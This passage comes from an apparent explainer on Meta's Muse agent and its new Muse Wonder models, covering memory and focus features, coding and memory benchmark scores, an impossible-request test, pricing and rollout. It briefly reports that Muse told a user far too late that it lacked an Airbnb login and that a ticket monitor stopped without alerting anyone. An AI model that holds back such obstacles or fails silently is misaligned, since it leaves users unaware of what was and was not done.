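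This works only if Muse recognises when it needs help. Meta says it trained Muse Spark 1.3 to notice when it is stuck "instead of hallucinating outcomes", and to ask the user. In use, Muse brought in the user at the right moment during the dental insurance call, but it mentioned far too late that it had no Airbnb login.

### Muse Wonder

On 12 October, Meta released two more capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. It added both to Muse Code, but only paying subscribers can use Full. Meta emphasises the models' "Active Memory", the ability to find the right details from earlier conversations, and "Active Focus", the ability to continue with a difficult job. Active Focus includes recovering from mistakes (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini*). Both abilities would address weaknesses that testers found in Muse, such as the ticket monitor that stopped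 without alerting anyone.

Meta's coding scores for the new models are uneven. Muse Wonder Full reached 79.0% on DeepSWE, ahead of 74.2% for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, according to Le Fil IA's *Meta lance Muse Wonder et Muse Wonder Full* (2026). But on ProgramBench, another coding test, the standard Muse Wonder scored 50.0%, against 70.5% for Opus 5.5. Muse Spark 1.3 had already beaten Opus 5.5's DeepSWE score in September, so a lead on that test doesn't show that a model is better at programming in general.

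Le Fil IA reports that Muse Wonder Full came first on 6 of the 14 lines in Meta's table. The standard Muse Wonder scored 85.6 on MemoryBench, the best of the five models compared. That is encouraging for an agent that relies heavily on its notes, but these are Meta's own figures.

The Rundown University's *Meta Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a small outside test of how Muse Wonder handles an impossible request. The testers gave it a workshop plan, then changed the requirements until they contradicted each other. To pass, Muse Wonder had to explain the conflict and ask what could change, and its answer passed. An agent should respond the same way when a user asks for a $600 weekend that costs $900. But the test took place in Muse Code, and the model didn't use a browser or any other tools.

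Meta also worked on the problem that models with similar scores can differ widely on unfamiliar tasks. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full did better on tasks outside its main training than Muse Spark 1.3's results would predict. This may matter more to Muse users than the coding scores, since a local dentist's website is unfamiliar to almost any model. However, the comparison was for Full, and Meta has promised to put the standard Muse Wonder in Muse.

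Meta said in October that Muse Wonder would "soon power experiences in Muse", starting with subscribers. It would also help create "artifacts", finished products such as documents and small apps. No one has confirmed that either change has happened. Meta plans to use Muse Wonder later to develop specialised models for free users. Cost is probably one reason for starting with subscribers, because Meta charges programmers $20 per million tokens of Muse Wonder output, nearly five times the ordinary price for Muse Spark 1.3.

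To see whether the new model has arrived, a subscriber could try looking for its name in the session logs, as James did in September.
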